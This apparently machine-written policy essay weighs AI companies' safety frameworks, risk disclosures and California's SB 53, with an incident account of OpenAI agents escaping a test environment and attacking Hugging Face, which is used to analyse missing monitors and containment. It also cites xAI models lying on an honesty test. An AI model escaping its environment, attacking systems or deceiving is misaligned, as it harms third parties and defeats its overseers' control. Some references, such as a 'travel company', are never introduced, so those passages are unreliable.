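| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute campaigns on the risks of AI. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades.

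The reviewers put OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. Five weeks after the cutoff for evidence, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during one of its own risk assessments and attacked Hugging Face. The six indicators in that category cover how thoroughly a company tests its models, who reviews the results, and whether it pays outsiders to find flaws, but not whether the tests are contained. Thorough testing often means running a capable model with its safeguards off, so a company that does more to meet its duty to test also creates more chances for an accident.

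### Disputes over whether companies kept their word

The Midas Project, a campaign group, tracks whether AI companies follow their own policies. Gallagher describes several disputed cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The clearest case concerns xAI. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own is more dangerous if it lies. xAI later released another model that lied 49% of the time.

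The other cases depend on how the wording of a developer's framework is interpreted. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. In the same month Google released an update that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. Its framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first pointed to its tests of the earlier model, then said it had also run additional ones.

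A campaign group chose these cases, so they don't show how often companies break their rules. But in each case the company interpreted its own promise, and nobody else had the authority to reject that interpretation before release. Because xAI's limit was a number, outsiders could at least see the problem immediately. But a score of 49% could come from a more honest model or from one trained to pass that test.

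### Incidents that companies had warned about

US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable if they mislead investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these warnings with what later went wrong.

Researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Two language models classified each incident by type of harm, from a list of 24 risk types, and by who had provided or deployed the system. The models then classified the risks in the filings in the same way. People checked samples and mostly agreed with the models. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had ever mentioned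 that type of risk.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and after it | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents at Google show that a company's risk disclosures can cover one type of harm and miss another. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company had already warned of that kind of harm in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. The parent company did not mention that type of harm in its filings before or afterwards.

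Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases involving disinformation, damage to the news and information people rely on, or concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues explain this gap by who can make the company pay. A crash leads to lawsuits and recalls, which matter to investors, but few people can sue over the decline of the press. This explanation is plausible and fits the economic argument for liability, but it remains an inference because the researchers observed filings, not costs.

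The researchers can't show that a warning prevented anything, and some of their figures suggest that companies mostly just record risks. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to mention the incident in a revised warning. When companies did change a product, they were responding to regulators, courts or the press, as when the robotaxi firm Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles after a crash in 2023.

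Companies have warned about more kinds of harm, and the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the number of these incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, while incidents of a disclosed type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. This increase doesn't show that the warnings failed, because people also used far more AI.

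The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss unreported harm. Matching by risk type is also generous, because it counts a general sentence about inaccurate chatbots as a warning of a specific failure. The largest gap is that private companies do not file these reports, so the study could not include OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any listed company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

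### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on its most serious incident, with a timeline that shows several chances to prevent the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI saw | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not become clear to the leaders who handled the July incident |
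| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, told its maker about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
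| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that its own agents were responsible | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

The agents got out again on 8 July, a day after testing resumed, and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it announced the intrusion, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. Hugging Face spent several days looking for a human attacker or another company's agent because OpenAI, the only firm that could have identified the source, had not noticed.

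OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time, but the people who saw the first signs in May were not the people deciding what to do in July. Similarly, the travel company's supervisor understood the problem but had no authority to switch off the agent. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general blaming a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. The timeline shows poor escalation, but ordinary confusion between teams could also have caused that.

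According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran without the instructions, automated reviewers and filters that safeguard the company's public products. They also ran without the monitors that read a model's reasoning, although those monitors already covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents.

OpenAI removed the filters to measure how well the models could attack a system, but that was no reason to leave out the monitors, because reading a model's reasoning doesn't stop it from showing what it can do. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public product's instructions and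 software.

Both estimates are probably optimistic. OpenAI made them after the event, about its own products, and it had improved its monitors by studying this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had not stopped the test after the alert of 27 June. Still, even a much weaker monitor would have given OpenAI a better chance than no monitor.

The design of the test added to the danger. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. Because the agents had no acceptable way to give up, they kept trying to succeed by unacceptable means. Removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for stopping, would have taken little effort. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

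METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied for free, and that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An outsider could hardly have afforded the same inquiry without OpenAI's help, though that help doesn't mean METR's findings are wrong. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

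The company has not given the public the same detail about every incident that California alleges, which include some at Australian government websites.

The incidents of July and 20 September differed in size and kind, so they allow only a weak comparison. In the July incident, weeks passed between the first signs and an effective response. In September, according to California, OpenAI detected an agent outside its environment within minutes, though people took another two hours to stop the run. Detection seems to have improved a great deal, and the ability to stop a run somewhat less. OpenAI had tightened its security between the two incidents, but the agent still got out.

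### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies can also change a safety framework when it becomes inconvenient. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across successive public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Of the 306 commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as improvements, weaker commitments would make up slightly under half of all the changes. The frameworks have grown longer while many of their older promises have become looser. A simple count isn't enough to tell whether they are safer overall, because a company could add ten promises about paperwork and remove one about pausing.

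Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own announcement or list of changes. For 64% of the changes, they could not. In roughly half of those cases the company mentioned the general subject but not the particular change, and in the rest it mentioned neither. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research, for instance, used to give doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The company replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its definitions.

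Zhu does not infer intent from this, and the people who write such announcements may just be proud of the new parts. The study's main weakness is that Claude models did the first round of coding and the repeat checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements. No second person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models that coded a sample differed by a few percentage points but found the same pattern.

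The best-known revision is Anthropic's. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave the familiar reason that rivals were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a company that judges its own tests, and must stop work if a model passes a certain level, has a strong reason to find that the model hasn't reached it.

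The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

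### Pauses that nobody had promised

The same companies then stopped work several times. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, and the company said the cost and delay were significant. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September and later dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, which had removed its pledge to pause, halted evaluations after its own models entered real organisations' systems.

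These pauses are better evidence of prevention than any framework, because a model that isn't running can't attack anybody. But nobody can count the harm they prevented. Most of the pauses came after agents had entered other people's systems, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A leading company loses much less from a pause of a few weeks than from the open-ended one Anthropic originally promised, so a company's willingness to take a short pause is weak evidence that it would accept a long one.

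Astra is the strongest evidence for the frameworks, because a written rule seems to have made OpenAI tighten its controls before the model had harmed anyone. However, the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier, so OpenAI might have been just as cautious without the rule.

A written pledge can still matter when a company breaks it, because employees, journalists and courts can compare the pledge with the company's conduct. Anthropic avoided that comparison by changing its pledge first. GovAI may be right that this was more honest, but the change also removed the standard that others would have used to criticise the company.

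### Enforcement so far

California's SB 53 was supposed to make such promises harder to ignore. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to follow their published frameworks. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Zhu's data allow an early check on that rule. Readers could not identify 60% of the changes from the companies' own accounts before 2026, and 67% since then. With only three revisions in the first group and five in the second, this doesn't show that the law made matters worse, but there is no sign of improvement. A company can justify changing its framework without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions,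 but did not for version 3.0.

The law also applies to whichever document a company designates. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, California could never enforce Anthropic's most detailed promises, and an auditor who checked the company against the framework would probably find that it had complied. In Anthropic's defence, a company may be willing to promise more in a voluntary policy if it doesn't risk a fine for falling short. The framework also lists its changes, which SB 53 does not require, but Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions that readers would need to check the list.

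SB 53's fines are small for the companies its main duties cover. Those companies have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

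California sued over the Hugging Face attack under nuisance and unfair competition law, so the suit provides little evidence about how well SB 53 works.

The European record is even shorter. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, too recently to judge the result. The duties of deployers of high-risk systems have not begun, so their effects cannot be measured yet.

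The EU and California are both trying to find people who can check AI companies' claims. The Next Web reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, and that California's legislature passed a bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. These checks would address the criticism that companies assess themselves, if the standards are good. Gallagher suggests copying American accounting, where companies follow rules that an independent board writes under a federal regulator's supervision.

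### What changed in American mines

A 2010 American law made publicly listed mining companies include their safety violations and deaths in their financial reports. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines owned by these companies with mines the law did not cover. Violations and injuries each fell by somewhat more than a tenth at the covered mines relative to the others. The extra safety came with a slight fall in output per worker.

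The same safety records were already public on a government website. The new law only put them in front of investors, which apparently was enough to make managers pay more attention. This is much stronger evidence of prevention than anything available for AI, because the study had a comparison group of similar mines and a reliable count of injuries.

Liability had a less welcome effect in the same industry. During the 1910s, most American states replaced negligence suits over workplace accidents with a requirement that employers compensate injured workers regardless of fault. The economist Price Fishback found in 1987 that fatal accidents in coal mines became more common after the change. Miners worked largely unsupervised and were paid by the amount of coal they dug, so once they could count on compensation, they had less reason to stop and secure a roof. Mine owners often found it cheaper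 to pay compensation than to watch every miner. Similarly, in the earlier example, deployers drop their own safeguards when the developer pays for every accident.

AI deployers resemble those miners because they work out of the developer's sight, which is a reason to give them duties of their own. The comparison is weaker for testing inside a laboratory, where the developer controls everything and nobody else could take more care.

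The lesson about disclosure is also hard to apply to AI. Mining companies had to report specific numbers for each mine, while AI companies mostly publish general warnings that rarely change after an incident. Government inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year and check what the operators report. Under the AI Act, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and several of the most important developers are private companies that file nothing with American securities regulators. Mining accidents were also common enough for researchers to detect a drop of a tenth. If a duty lowered the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, detecting the difference could take decades.

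Smaller failures happen often enough to count. A law could require every large developer to publish, each quarter, how many times an agent had left its permitted environment, how long the company took to notice, and how long it took to stop the agent. Inspectors could check a sample of the records. If every company used the same definition of an incident, researchers could compare companies before and after a new rule, much as Christensen's team compared mines. The public also wouldn't have to rely on a lawsuit to learn whether a company had lost control of its agents 27 times or more than 80.
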